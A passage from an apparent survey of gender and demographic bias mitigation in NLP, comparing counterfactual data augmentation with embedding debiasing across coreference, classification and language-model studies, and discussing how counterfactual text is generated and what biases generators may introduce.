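Debiasing the embeddings before training had little effect. Lu and colleagues infer that the system relearned the bias from the task's text, because debiasing the embeddings again after training lowered the score from 2.50 to 1.38 (fourth row). The second debiasing would have changed nothing if the embeddings had stayed debiased during training. Debiasing only after training removed most of the bias but lowered F1 by three points. CDA removed about as much bias and lowered F1 by less than 0.1 points.

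Combining CDA with debiasing after training reversed the bias. In the last two rows, the signed bias equals the unsigned bias in size, which is possible only if practically every occupation leaned towards "she". Lu and colleagues call this overcorrection but do not explain it. Perhaps the rest of the network had learned to compensate for the gender component in its embeddings, and kept compensating after it was removed.

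### A recurrent language model

The third system was a small recurrent language model that learned its embeddings along with its other weights, so Lu and colleagues could debias the embeddings only after training.

| | Perplexity | Bias | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4 | 0.054 | |
| Embeddings debiased after training | 1,128.2 | 0.015 | −72% |
| CDA, grammatical swap | 84.0 | 0.029 | −46% |
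| CDA, naive swap | 83.6 | 0.008 | −85% |

A bias of 0.054 means that a typical occupation was about 5.5% more probable after one pronoun than after the other. The naive swap reduced this to less than 1%. Debiasing the embeddings also reduced it, but left the model with a perplexity of 1,128, which makes it useless. The later layers had adapted to the original embeddings and did not work with the changed ones.

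The naive swap replaces every gendered word on the list, while the grammatical swap leaves some unchanged, mainly those that refer to someone with a proper name. The grammatical swap therefore leaves more of the original imbalance in the text. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that it can also strengthen a stereotype. If "he" refers to Tom, a powerful executive, the copy added to the original text keeps "he", so the association between "he" and power occurs twice as often as before.

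This comparison is unfair to embedding debiasing, because nobody would use a method that damages a language model so badly. Bordia and Bowman's penalty, which acts on the embeddings during training, would be a fairer comparison, since it reduced bias on the same collection of Wikipedia articles with almost no increase in perplexity. But they used a different model and measure, so we can't tell which method works better.

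### The same swap in training and in the test

Lu and colleagues use the same program to create the copies for CDA and the matched pairs for their test. They acknowledge that the naive version of CDA should therefore remove the measured bias completely. A critic could conclude that the experiments show only that a model treats "he" and "she" alike after training on text that uses them alike.

None of the occupations in the test is on the swap list, and the model never trained on the templates, so it had to apply what it learned from ordinary text to new sentences. But the experiments can't show whether bias decreased for gendered words not on the list, or on a task where bias takes another form.

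WinoBias, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, is a somewhat more independent test. They also invented gender swapping independently of Lu and colleagues. They found that over 80% of the people and groups referred to with gendered pronouns in the text used to train coreference systems were male. References to men were also more than twice as likely as references to women to include a job title. They retrained Lee and colleagues' system with several remedies, and replaced names with codes such as "E1" so that the swapped pronouns wouldn't conflict with the names.

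| | Gap, meaning needed | Gap, grammar sufficient | F1 on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 26.6 | 13.5 | 67.7 |
| Names replaced | 21.3 | 16.1 | 66.4 |
| Names replaced, debiased embeddings | 7.9 | 0.9 | 66.5 |
| Names replaced, augmentation | 5.9 | 2.8 | 66.2 |
| All three | 1.1 | 2.1 | 66.3 |

The gap is the difference in F1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. In some test sentences, one has to understand the situation to know whom the pronoun refers to, while in others the grammar is enough. Debiased embeddings did almost as well as augmentation on the first kind and better on the second, so augmentation does not always have the advantage it had in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

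The result also depends on the source of a system's bias. An older coreference system used lists of how often phrases refer to men and to women. Balancing these lists reduced its gap on the first kind of sentence from 9.1 to 0.2, while augmentation reduced it only to 7.7.

WinoBias was designed to be difficult. On ordinary text with the genders reversed, the F1 of Lee and colleagues' system was only 0.5 points lower than on the original text, so the system made little use of gender when better clues were available. WinoBias's sentences and scoring are independent of augmentation, but its gendered words are not, because its sentences differ in "he" and "she", which augmentation swaps.

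*Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) repeated the comparison with the contextual model ELMo. Augmentation reduced the WinoBias gap to an insignificant level. Neutralizing the embeddings worked less well and left a gap on sentences that require understanding the situation.

### Abusive language detection

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared the two methods on detecting sexist tweets, a task that does not involve linking pronouns to occupations. They trained three kinds of neural network and tested them on 576 matched pairs of template sentences. Each pair has one male and one female version, so the false positive equality difference is the gap between the false positive rates for the male and female sentences.

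| Gap in false positive rates | Original | Debiased embeddings | Gender swap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 26.3 points | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Recurrent network | 25.4 points | 27.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Recurrent network with attention | 30.6 points | 33.0 | 9.8 | 5.9 |

Debiased embeddings widened the gap in all three networks, while swapping gendered words in the training data greatly reduced it. This is probably because the classifiers learned from the tweets to associate words like "woman" with sexism. Researchers had found many of the tweets by searching for terms such as "feminazi", so harmless mentions of women were scarce. Hard debiasing does not affect this association, and it leaves "woman" a gendered word, so a classifier can still learn to react to it.

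However, the classifiers did poorly on the test. With swapped training data, their AUC on the template sentences was between 0.66 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The swap made the errors more equal, but many remained. On ordinary tweets, AUC fell by about 0.01.

### Scores that share the swap list

Webster and colleagues' results for the large BERT model come closest to confirming the critic's suspicion. They trained it with two-sided CDA and used five measures, all of which should ideally be near zero:

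- Coreference: the correlation between how readily a system links "she" to an occupation and the share of women in that occupation.
- Similarity: the same kind of correlation for a system that compares sentences like "A woman is walking" and "A nurse is walking".
- Completions with gendered nouns: the average number of words that the model suggests significantly more often for one gender, in sentences like "The poetess likes to ___".
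- Completions with first names: the same count for sentences about people like "Maria".
- Biographies: how steeply the gap in true positive rates between women and men changes with the share of women in an occupation, in Bias in Bios.

| | Gendered words from the swap list | Original | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | Yes | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Similarity | Yes | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Completions with gendered nouns | Yes | 1.0 | 0.1 |
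| Completions with first names | No | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Biographies | No | 0.29 | 0.32 |

CDA improved the three scores that rely on words from the list and had little effect on the other two. Accuracy on the tasks stayed within one percentage point of the original. Webster and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the biography results, because some of the occupation labels are wrong. But the biography test is the only one of the five that uses real texts, and it is the closest to a hiring decision.

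### Augmentation and projection on the same embeddings

Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word2vec embeddings on news articles and on Wikipedia and compared CDA with hard debiasing. The table shows WEAT effect sizes for the naive swap and for hard debiasing with a two-dimensional gender subspace.

| | Original | CDA | Hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and the arts, news | 1.32 | 0.67 | −0.73 |
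| Mathematics and the arts, Wikipedia | 1.64 | 1.58 | 1.05 |
| Career and family, news | 1.74 | 1.79 | 1.15 |
| Career and family, Wikipedia | 1.88 | 1.87 | 1.67 |

By this measure, hard debiasing was better. CDA barely changed the result for mathematics on Wikipedia, which is surprising because that test uses words that CDA swaps, such as "man" and "sister". One possible reason is that the effect size can stay high even when the differences between cosines become very small.

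The ranking reversed on a test of gender information that embeddings should keep, which consists of 506 analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". The original embeddings got 9.3% wrong on the news articles and 8.7% on Wikipedia. The best version of hard debiasing raised the error rates to 27.1% and 18.8%, while every version of augmentation did slightly better than the original embeddings. Hall Maudslay and colleagues concluded that hard debiasing removes too much information about gender.

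This test favours augmentation, because pairs like boy–girl and nephew–niece are on the swap list. In the augmented text, "girl" occurs in the same contexts as "boy", except that the other listed words in those contexts are swapped too, so training treats the two words as exact counterparts. WEAT also favours hard debiasing, which directly changes the cosines that WEAT measures. The methods differed little on two tests that were more neutral. Their embeddings agreed about equally well with human judgements of word similarity, and no method improved the classification of film reviews by more than 1.1%.

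### Associations carried by unlisted words

Suppose "Amy" occurs 30 times near "family" and 10 times near "office". None of these words is on the swap list, so the copies repeat them unchanged and the counts become 60 and 20, which is still a ratio of three to one. CDA weakens the link between "Amy" and "she", because the copies put "he" near "Amy", but it can't weaken the link between "Amy" and "family". This explains the career and family results above, which compare male and female first names.

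Augmentation also preserves stereotypes that connect two neutral words. If articles often describe nurses as caring and surgeons as brilliant, the copies do too. But augmentation should weaken some similarities. If "nurse" and "receptionist" are similar partly because both occur near "she", that reason disappears once both occur as often near "he".

The naive swap did not break up these groups of words. Hall Maudslay and colleagues repeated Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test on the 1,000 most gendered words. The original embeddings scored close to 1, where 1 means that the clusters match the words' original bias perfectly. Only augmentation that also swapped first names reduced the score substantially, to 0.42 for news and 0.61 for Wikipedia when combined with substitution. Adding the same names to hard debiasing reduced the score by only 11% and 1% respectively, so a longer word list doesn't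 fully explain the improvement. Even with names swapped, a classifier could recover the original bias of 88.9% of the words on Wikipedia.

Complete removal may not be desirable. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example of "engineer" and "car", which are both stereotypically male but also have an obvious connection unrelated to gender.

A longer list can't solve the whole problem either, because some strongly gendered words, such as "uterus" and "breastfeed", have no male counterpart. Some pairs may also do harm. For example, Lu and colleagues' list pairs "manager" with "manageress", which treats "manager" as a word for a man, although it now refers to people of any gender.

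Webster and colleagues found that augmentation generalised somewhat to names left off the swap list, but most of the benefit went to the names on it. They trained BERT further on text in which they had swapped only first names starting with A to M, then counted the gendered completions for both these and other names. When each replacement name was of a random gender, the average count fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for the swapped names and from 2.5 to 2.0 for names starting with N to Z.

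### A test without gendered words

Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, examined whether such associations affect a task. In "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", "they" refers to the nurse. If the nurse likes the doctor instead, "they" refers to the doctor. A system is biased if it gets the first version right more often than the second, because "beautiful" and "nurse" are both stereotypically female. The sentences contain no gendered words, so a swap list would leave them unchanged.

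The coreference system used both static embeddings and ELMo, and Dawkins debiased only the static ones. The table gives the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, measured in F1 points for WinoBias and accuracy points for SoWinoBias.

| Static embeddings | WinoBias | WinoBias with CDA | SoWinoBias | SoWinoBias with CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 29.0 | 8.0 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
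| Hard-debiased GloVe | 7.4 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate | 2.3 | 7.0 (reversed) | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| GloVe after INLP | 10.0 | 7.1 | 22.4 | 8.3 |

Embedding debiasing alone did little to reduce the gap on SoWinoBias, and INLP, which removes more gender information than hard debiasing, increased it. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) alone reduced the gap by almost two thirds. This suggests that, at least in this system, much of the bias between neutral words depended on their shared connection with gendered words.

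But the combination of CDA and hard debiasing had the smallest gap on WinoBias and by far the largest on SoWinoBias. Someone who tested only with "he" and "she" would have chosen the worst system for sentences with "they". All the SoWinoBias sentences follow a single pattern with a few dozen different words, so individual results could be flukes. The table is still a good reason not to judge a combination of remedies by one test.

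### Additional training of finished language models

In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) compared five debiasing methods on BERT, two similar models and GPT-2. The methods were CDA, dropout, SentDebias, INLP and the prompt-based Self-Debias. For CDA, they trained the pretrained models further on augmented Wikipedia sentences. For dropout, they trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia sentences while randomly switching off more of the network than usual. The table shows the results for gender.

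| | SEAT, average effect size | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.62 | 60.3 | 57.3 | 4.5 |
| CDA | 0.72 | 59.6 | 56.1 | 4.1 |
| Dropout | 0.77 | 60.7 | 55.3 | 4.2 |
| INLP | 0.20 | 57.3 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| SentDebias | 0.43 | 59.4 | 52.3 | 4.5 |
| Self-Debias | not applicable | 59.3 | 52.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 62.7 | 56.9 | 30.2 |
| CDA | 0.48 | 64.0 | 56.9 | 35.3 |
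| Dropout | 0.48 | 63.4 | 57.6 | 37.4 |
| INLP | 0.12 | 60.2 | 53.4 | 42.5 |
| SentDebias | 0.25 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 65.5 |
| Self-Debias | not applicable | 60.8 | 56.1 | 31.9 |

An unbiased model would score 0 on SEAT and 50 on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. BERT's perplexities are approximate and not comparable with GPT-2's. CDA brought BERT slightly closer to 50 on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs but worsened its SEAT score, and it improved none of GPT-2's scores.

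CDA looked better for race and religion. In GPT-2, the average SEAT effect size fell from 0.45 to 0.14 for race and from 0.38 to 0.14 for religion. But dropout, which swaps no words, reduced them to 0.16 and 0.13. The two methods also had nearly the same effect on GPT-2's gender score and perplexity. The extra training on Wikipedia that both methods share probably accounts for most of these changes. A study of CDA therefore needs a control model given the same amount of extra training on unswapped text.

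Meade and colleagues considered Self-Debias the strongest method because it improved nearly all StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores. But it only affects the text a model generates, so it can't help a classifier built on the model. It also did badly in Liu and colleagues' later tests on Llama 3 8B.

These results don't show that CDA is ineffective. The three tests are unreliable, and GPT-2 showed no significant gender bias on SEAT even before debiasing. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 items about religion, so each one changes the score by about a percentage point. The additional training was also short compared with the original pre-training. The study does show that a brief phase of CDA is not a dependable way to reduce bias in a model that has already been trained. On these tests, the methods that edit vectors often changed the scores more, but they usually also raised perplexity more.

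### Changing part of the pre-training text

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Rewriting History* that the counts matter. They used the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model whose training text and intermediate versions are public. They went back to an early version and repeated the next part of the training with altered text. In documents that mentioned an occupation for which the model was biased, they changed all the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender. As a control, they repeated the same part several times with the original text, because even identical training runs gave slightly different results.

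Training on the changed text reduced the WinoBias gap in both models, for male and female occupations alike. Since the control had the same amount of training on otherwise identical text, the pronouns must have caused the difference. The reduction was larger in the smaller model, which also started out more biased. Some bias remained, as one would expect after changing only a short stretch of the training text. Nadkarni and colleagues do not claim that these pronouns are the only cause of the bias.

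Their method is closer to one-sided CDA than to balanced augmentation, because all the changed pronouns go against the stereotype. They also selected WinoBias sentences on which the model was already biased, so the results don't show the effect on a typical sentence. *Pythia* (2023), a paper on another family of open models, also describes training on text with swapped pronouns. The swaps caused no major drop in the models' accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage, so at least in these models, they did little harm to general language modelling.

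## Writing counterfactual text that is grammatical and plausible

Counterfactual data augmentation usually relies on a list of word pairs such as he–she and king–queen. A program that only looks words up on a list ignores what they mean in a sentence, so it makes mistakes like these:

| Original | After the swap | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| "her teacher was proud of her" | "him teacher was proud of him" | "Her" can correspond to "his" or "him" |
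| "Queen Elizabeth" | "King Elizabeth" | The title changes but the name doesn't |
| "her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" | "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy" | Both words are also names of degrees |
| "When he was just a kid, Mark ..." | "When she was just a kid, Mark ..." | The pronoun changes but the name doesn't |
| "Laura ... after teaching herself some Python" | "Anthony ... after teaching herself some Python" | "Herself" is missing from the list |

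The last three examples are from *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, in which Tokpo and Calders (2023) ran a widely used swapping program on biographies. In English, such errors may do little harm to a language model. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the naive swap raised perplexity slightly less than the grammatical one. These errors matter more in other languages, and when another model learns from the faulty sentences how to rewrite text.

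### Rules for pronouns and names

Lu and colleagues fix the first two errors with rules. Their program uses part-of-speech tags to determine whether "her" is a possessive, as in "her teacher", or an object, as in "proud of her", and replaces it with "his" or "him" accordingly. To avoid changing gendered words that refer to named people, such as "Queen" in "Queen Elizabeth", the program also needs labels showing which words refer to the same person. Coreference datasets already contain these labels. For other text, a coreference system has to predict them, and that system may have the same gender bias that the augmentation is meant to reduce.

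Leaving these words unchanged also preserves stereotypes about named people, so Hall Maudslay and colleagues swap first names too. They start from a US government list that counts how many boys and girls received each name:

1. Take the 2,500 most common names of each gender. Describe each by two numbers: how often people gave it to its more common gender, and how often to the other.
2. Treat these numbers as coordinates and measure the distance between every male and every female name.
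3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance, using a standard procedure called the Hungarian method.

Suppose the counts, in thousands, are (50, 0) for John, (20, 10) for Jordan, (45, 0) for Mary and (18, 9) for Taylor. Pairing John with Mary and Jordan with Taylor gives a total distance of 7.2, and the other pairing gives 60.2.

The program has to pair names that are similar both in how common they are and in how strongly they are gendered. If it paired Taylor with John because they were equally common, a text about a man called Taylor would become one about "John" with female pronouns. If it paired James with the much rarer Sybil because both are strongly gendered, nearly every "Sybil" in the new text would come from a text about a man, and the name would end up with the associations of James. Some names, such as "Rose" and "Mark", are also ordinary words, so the program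 has to recognise when they are names.

When combined with substitution, which swaps each document with a probability of one half, this method had an average WEAT effect size of 0.95, compared with 1.39 for the best version without names.

### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, other words have to agree with a noun's gender. "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) becomes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta" for a woman, so four words change. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, developed a method for this with four steps:

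1. Analyse the sentence's structure and find each word's dictionary form and grammatical tags, including gender.
2. Change the gender tag of a noun that refers to a person.
3. Infer which other tags have to change.
4. Produce the form of each word that matches its new tag.

The third step uses a model that gives every possible set of tags $m$ a probability:

$$\Pr(m) \propto \prod_{i} \phi_i(m_i) \prod_{(i,j)} \psi(m_i, m_j)$$

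The second product runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and $\psi$ is high if their tags agree as the language requires. The model learns $\psi$ from annotated sentences. The factor $\phi_i$ is a constant $\alpha > 1$ if word $i$ keeps its original tag and 1 if it doesn't, which discourages unnecessary changes.

Suppose $\psi$ is 10 for an adjective that agrees with its noun and 1 for one that doesn't, and $\alpha$ is 2.7, the value the researchers chose. When the engineer is changed to a woman, leaving "alemán" masculine scores 2.7 × 1 and making it feminine scores 1 × 10. The model therefore gives "alemana" a probability of 10/12.7, or 79%.

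The method found about 74% of the other words that had to change in Spanish, and 62% in Hebrew. It ignores coreference, so in "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), it may make the engineer a woman and leave the writer a man.

To test the effect on bias, Zmigrod and colleagues trained language models on Wikipedia text in four languages. The table shows the log probabilities that the Spanish models assigned to four ways of writing "the good engineer".

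| Phrase | Original text | Plain swap | Re-inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| El ingeniero bueno (male) | −27.63 | −27.80 | −28.50 |
| La ingeniera buena (female) | −31.34 | −31.65 | −30.46 |
| El ingeniera bueno (ungrammatical) | −32.22 | −27.06 | −33.49 |
| La ingeniero buena (ungrammatical) | −33.22 | −32.80 | −33.56 |

The original model considered the male phrase 41 times as probable as the female one. Re-inflection reduced this to 7 times. The plain swap left the gap about as large as before and made an ungrammatical phrase the most probable of all. (The paper reports a log gap of 6.2 for the plain swap, but its own probabilities give 3.85.)

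Re-inflection reduced the log gap by an average factor of 2.5 across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, with reductions ranging from a factor of 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. It also improved on the plain swap in grammar in every language except Hebrew, where the method made more errors than in the other languages.

A rougher alternative is to swap the gendered words in English and machine-translate the result, as *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) does for translation systems. This avoids the grammatical analysis, but the translation system may restore the stereotype, for example by translating a female engineer as male.

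### Learning from human rewrites

A model can learn to rewrite text from human examples, without needing rules that anticipate every case. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) paid 524 crowd workers to produce such examples. Their dataset, PANDA, has 98,583 pairs, each containing a text and a version in which a worker changed the gender, race or age of someone mentioned. They used it to train BART, a model that turns one text into another. The resulting "perturber" takes a text, a word in it and a target group, and writes the new version.

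One test sentence is "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her". A rule-based program changed "her friends cheek" to "him friends cheek". The perturber changed it to "his friends cheek" and kept the final "her", which refers to the friend.

Qian and colleagues then rewrote the training text of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the rewritten text. They did this with a smaller and a larger corpus, without changing the amount of text in either. One of their tests, HolisticBias, measures how often a model assigns significantly different probabilities to template sentences that differ only in how they describe a person.

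| | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1% | 19.9% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3% | 23.8% | 28.4% | 27.6% |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9% | 38.9% | 36.4% | 41.7% |
| Significant WEAT and SEAT tests | 53.5% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 36.7% |
| Average accuracy on six language tasks | 83.3% | 83.3% | 84.3% | 84.7% |

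The rewriting did not reduce accuracy. It helped most with gender, perhaps because 70% of the human rewrites concern gender, compared with about 15% each for race and age. With the larger corpus, the age score got worse, as did the CrowS-Pairs score for race, which rose from 53.9 to 57.6.

They also fine-tuned models on rewritten task data. Afterwards, fewer of the models' predictions changed when the perturber rewrote a test sentence (3.2% instead of 4.7% for the larger RoBERTa). This is weaker evidence, because the perturber rewrote both the training data and the test sentences.

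### Generators that need no human rewrites

Human rewrites are expensive, and each new language needs its own. Tokpo and Calders instead automatically repair the faulty output of a word-list program. ELECTRA, a model trained to detect replaced words, marks implausible words such as "Spinster". BART replaces them, and a classifier discards any text that still appears to be about the original gender. Tokpo and Calders then train another BART model to turn the original texts into the repaired versions, penalizing it when its output keeps the original gender.

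A generator trained on unrepaired swaps changed the gender in only 66% of the biographies, compared with 99% for the full method. But the generator's better text reduced bias little or no more than the word list did. For an occupation classifier trained on deliberately skewed data, the gap in true positive rates between men and women was 0.105 without augmentation, 0.045 with the word list and 0.043 with the generator. For a toxicity classifier, the word list did slightly better, at 0.021 compared with 0.039.

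*FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) also automates the word list. The user supplies a single pair, such as she–he. A classifier learns to separate BERT's vectors for the two words, then finds other words that fall clearly on one side. To find a word's counterpart, a second network transforms the word's vector so that gender is confined to a few coordinates, replaces these with the average for the other gender, and reverses the transformation. The resulting list includes fraternity–sorority and tenor–soprano, though first names still come from Hall Maudslay's method. The remaining steps are similar to those of the 2023 generator.

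On biographies, the gap was 0.133 without augmentation, 0.055 with the manual list alone, 0.044 with the manual list and the repair, and 0.057 with the fully automatic method. Automation therefore saves work but doesn't reduce bias more than the manual list does. ChatGPT also wrote good counterfactuals without special training, though it sometimes left the names of public figures unchanged. Tokpo and Calders objected mainly to the cost of using it on large collections of text.

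### Adding context with a larger model

Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, address a different problem. Even a grammatical swap can be unlike the text a model originally learned from, so fine-tuning on it may damage the model's predictions. Their method, Context-CDA, has five steps:

1. Swap the gendered words in sentences from news commentary.
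2. Ask Llama 3 8B, which is larger than the models to be debiased, to rewrite each sentence with more context.
3. Use the small model to compute each rewrite's semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty about meaning.
4. Discard the 30% with the highest semantic entropy.
5. Fine-tune the small model on the rest.

To compute semantic entropy, one samples several versions of a sentence and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If $C$ is the set of groups and $p(C_j \mid x)$ the total probability of the versions in group $j$, then

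$$\text{SE}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j} \log p(C_j \mid x).$$

A single group with a probability of 0.9 gives a value of 0.11, and two groups with probabilities of 0.5 each give 0.69. A high value suggests that the sentence would be ambiguous or confusing to the small model.

The table gives the results for gender. The stereotype and CrowS-Pairs scores should be 50, and the other two should be as high as possible.

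| | Stereotype score | Language modelling score | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.0 | 79.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 |
| Plain swap | 58.6 | 68.4 | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| Context-CDA | 57.8 | 78.7 | 66.5 | 53.4 |
| GPT-2 | 63.2 | 77.5 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
| Plain swap | 57.3 | 69.6 | 59.4 | 50.0 |
| Context-CDA | 56.1 | 75.3 | 66.0 | 50.8 |

Context-CDA's main advantage over the plain swap is that it better preserves the quality of the model's predictions. The plain swap lowered BERT's language modelling score by 11 points and Context-CDA lowered it by one, while the stereotype scores from the two methods differed by less than a point. The other three models, DistilBERT, T5 and Llama 3.2 1B, also had better language modelling and ICAT scores with Context-CDA than with the plain swap.

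When Parihar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 to predict occupations from biographies, Context-CDA reduced bias only about as much as the plain swap. The experiment also lacks a control model trained on Llama's rewrites of unswapped sentences, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the swaps and how much from training on fluent text.

### What should stay the same?

In one PANDA text, convention required Queen Victoria, as an unmarried young woman, to live with her mother. The perturber changed her to King Victor, and in the rewritten version convention required him, as an unmarried young man, to live with his mother. The new text is grammatical, but the convention applied to women, and the perturber left the marriage to Albert unchanged.

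A program that changes "she" to "he" in a sentence about a nurse should not also change everything else that would have been different for a man. A man with the same talents and schooling might have been more likely to become a doctor, but changing "nurse" to "doctor" whenever the pronoun changes would put the stereotype back into the text. Augmentation differs in this respect from Kusner's counterfactual fairness, which takes into account how group membership affects other facts about a person.

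Qian and colleagues therefore change words that refer to a group but leave words that are only associated with a group, like "surgeon" and "pink". First names are an exception, which they do change. They also leave references to body parts unchanged, so that the data includes transgender people. They acknowledge that this approach weakens true associations along with stereotypes. It also introduces people who never existed. They advise against using it for purposes such as training systems that detect misinformation.

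The choice of what to hold fixed depends on what the model should learn to treat as independent of the group. Occupations are an easy case, but laws, historical customs and medical facts often depend on the group. It may be better to leave passages about them out of the augmentation, as one would with texts whose correct label changes with the group.

### Groups without a one-to-one swap

With two genders, each word has at most one obvious counterpart. Qian and colleagues use six racial and ethnic categories, so their program switches a text about an Asian woman to one of the other five categories at random. The categories come from the US census, which classifies people of Arab descent as white, a decision many dispute. Word lists often leave out "black" and "white" because the words usually refer to colours.

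Names are also a less reliable guide to race than to gender. A worker told to make someone called Malcolm African American could reasonably change the name or keep it, since Malcolm might already be black. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggested pairing names by race but expected suitable pairs to be hard to find.

With religion, more of the surrounding text has to change. Given the pair Catholic–Muslim, FairFlow rewrote a sentence about a man who converted from Orthodoxy to Roman Catholicism in 1579 to say that he converted to Sunni Islam. Llama 3 8B's version said he converted from Islam to Islam. FairFlow's version was better, but even it would be implausible if the next sentence described his baptism, and many religious practices have no close equivalent in other religions.

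Disability raises another problem, because people rarely mention its absence. If "the deaf student asked for an interpreter" becomes "the hearing student asked for an interpreter", readers will wonder why. Deleting "deaf" gives a more natural sentence, but it no longer mentions any group. To make the opposite change, a program would have to insert "deaf" into sentences about students in general, which would suggest that their deafness is relevant. PANDA covers neither religion nor disability. Qian and colleagues considered inserting attributes to represent people who belong to several groups, but left this for future work because of such complications.

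To write counterfactuals about non-binary people, a program can replace "he" or "she" with "they", provided it also changes "is" to "are". The reverse is harder because "they" can be ambiguous. In "every teacher loves their students", the teachers could be non-binary or of mixed gender, or the writer may not have specified their gender. Qian and colleagues combined these cases into one category, "non-binary or underspecified", so their results can't show how well the method works for non-binary people specifically. Tokpo and Calders's generators and the Context-CDA experiments covered only men and women.

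Adding a copy for every combination of groups also soon becomes impractical. With three gender categories and six racial ones, a text about one person has 18 versions. Substitution keeps the corpus the same size however many attributes vary.

### Bias from the model that writes the data

In one of Tokpo and Calders's example biographies, Amy has a Bachelor of Science and a Bachelor of Nursing. Their generator changed Amy to Frank and the nursing degree to a master's. One example doesn't establish a pattern, but a generator that often gave men higher degrees would add a new bias to the data. Swapping words from a list can't introduce this error, but Context-CDA is more exposed to it because it uses a larger model to add details.

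Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, studied what happens when a model is fine-tuned on text it wrote itself. They mixed real biographies with generated ones, which made up 0% to 50% of the training data. Adding generated biographies made Llama 3.1 8B better at recognising men's occupations and worse at recognising women's. The model also recommended higher salaries for men and women, but the increase was larger for men. When they repeated the process for several rounds, the bias in hiring recommendations grew.

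Most of these biographies came from prompts that asked for biased text, so the results probably overstate the risk from careful augmentation. But one condition used a neutral prompt with no gender cues and no attempt to balance the genders. This condition led to the largest disparities in hiring recommendations, so avoiding biased instructions is not enough.

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) found that fine-tuning on text generated by an ordinary model consistently reduced bias, while text from a model prompted to be biased could increase it. A model can also pass on errors that affect every group. In *Cyborg Data* (2025), the more an essay-scoring system learned from another model's grades, the lower the grades it gave to every demographic group examined. This is mainly a problem of severity, since bias between groups would require some groups' grades to fall more than others'.

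Developers can look for inherited bias by comparing the male and female versions of their texts, for instance by counting degrees or compliments, but this may miss some of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that when a model prompted to be obsessed with cats wrote only sequences of numbers, a model trained on those sequences sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of additional weights, so it may not occur with other kinds of training.

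Li and colleagues tried three remedies: marking generated texts as possibly biased, masking words that refer to groups, and penalising differences between the model's representations of generated and real text. Each helped with some tasks and kinds of bias, but none worked for all of them. Masking is also of little use for counterfactual augmentation, which depends on the words that masking hides.

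## Reducing false positives by adding training examples

A classifier trained on text where the word "gay" appears mostly in abuse needs more harmless examples of the word. These were scarce in the Wikipedia discussion-page comments used for training, so Dixon and colleagues added sentences from Wikipedia articles. Unlike counterfactual augmentation, their method swaps no words and adds only harmless examples. They assumed that article text is harmless, so they did not have to label all of it. To check this assumption, they labelled 1,000 of the added texts and found that 99.5% were harmless.

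### How many sentences to add

For each over-represented identity term, they added sentences until the toxic share of texts with the term matched the toxic share of the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has $N$ comments, of which a share $\tau$ is toxic, and a term appears in a share $p_{\text{tox}}$ of the toxic comments and a share $p$ of all comments. There are then $p_{\text{tox}}\,\tau N$ toxic comments with the term. For these to be a share $\tau$ of all texts with the term, there must be $p_{\text{tox}} N$ such texts in total. The dataset already has $pN$, so the number to add is

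$$N\,(p_{\text{tox}} - p).$$

For "gay", this is 127,820 × (0.03 − 0.005), or about 3,200. About 640 comments in the dataset contain the word, and about 370 of them are toxic. Adding 3,200 harmless texts with the word lowers the toxic share to 370/3,840, or 9.6%.

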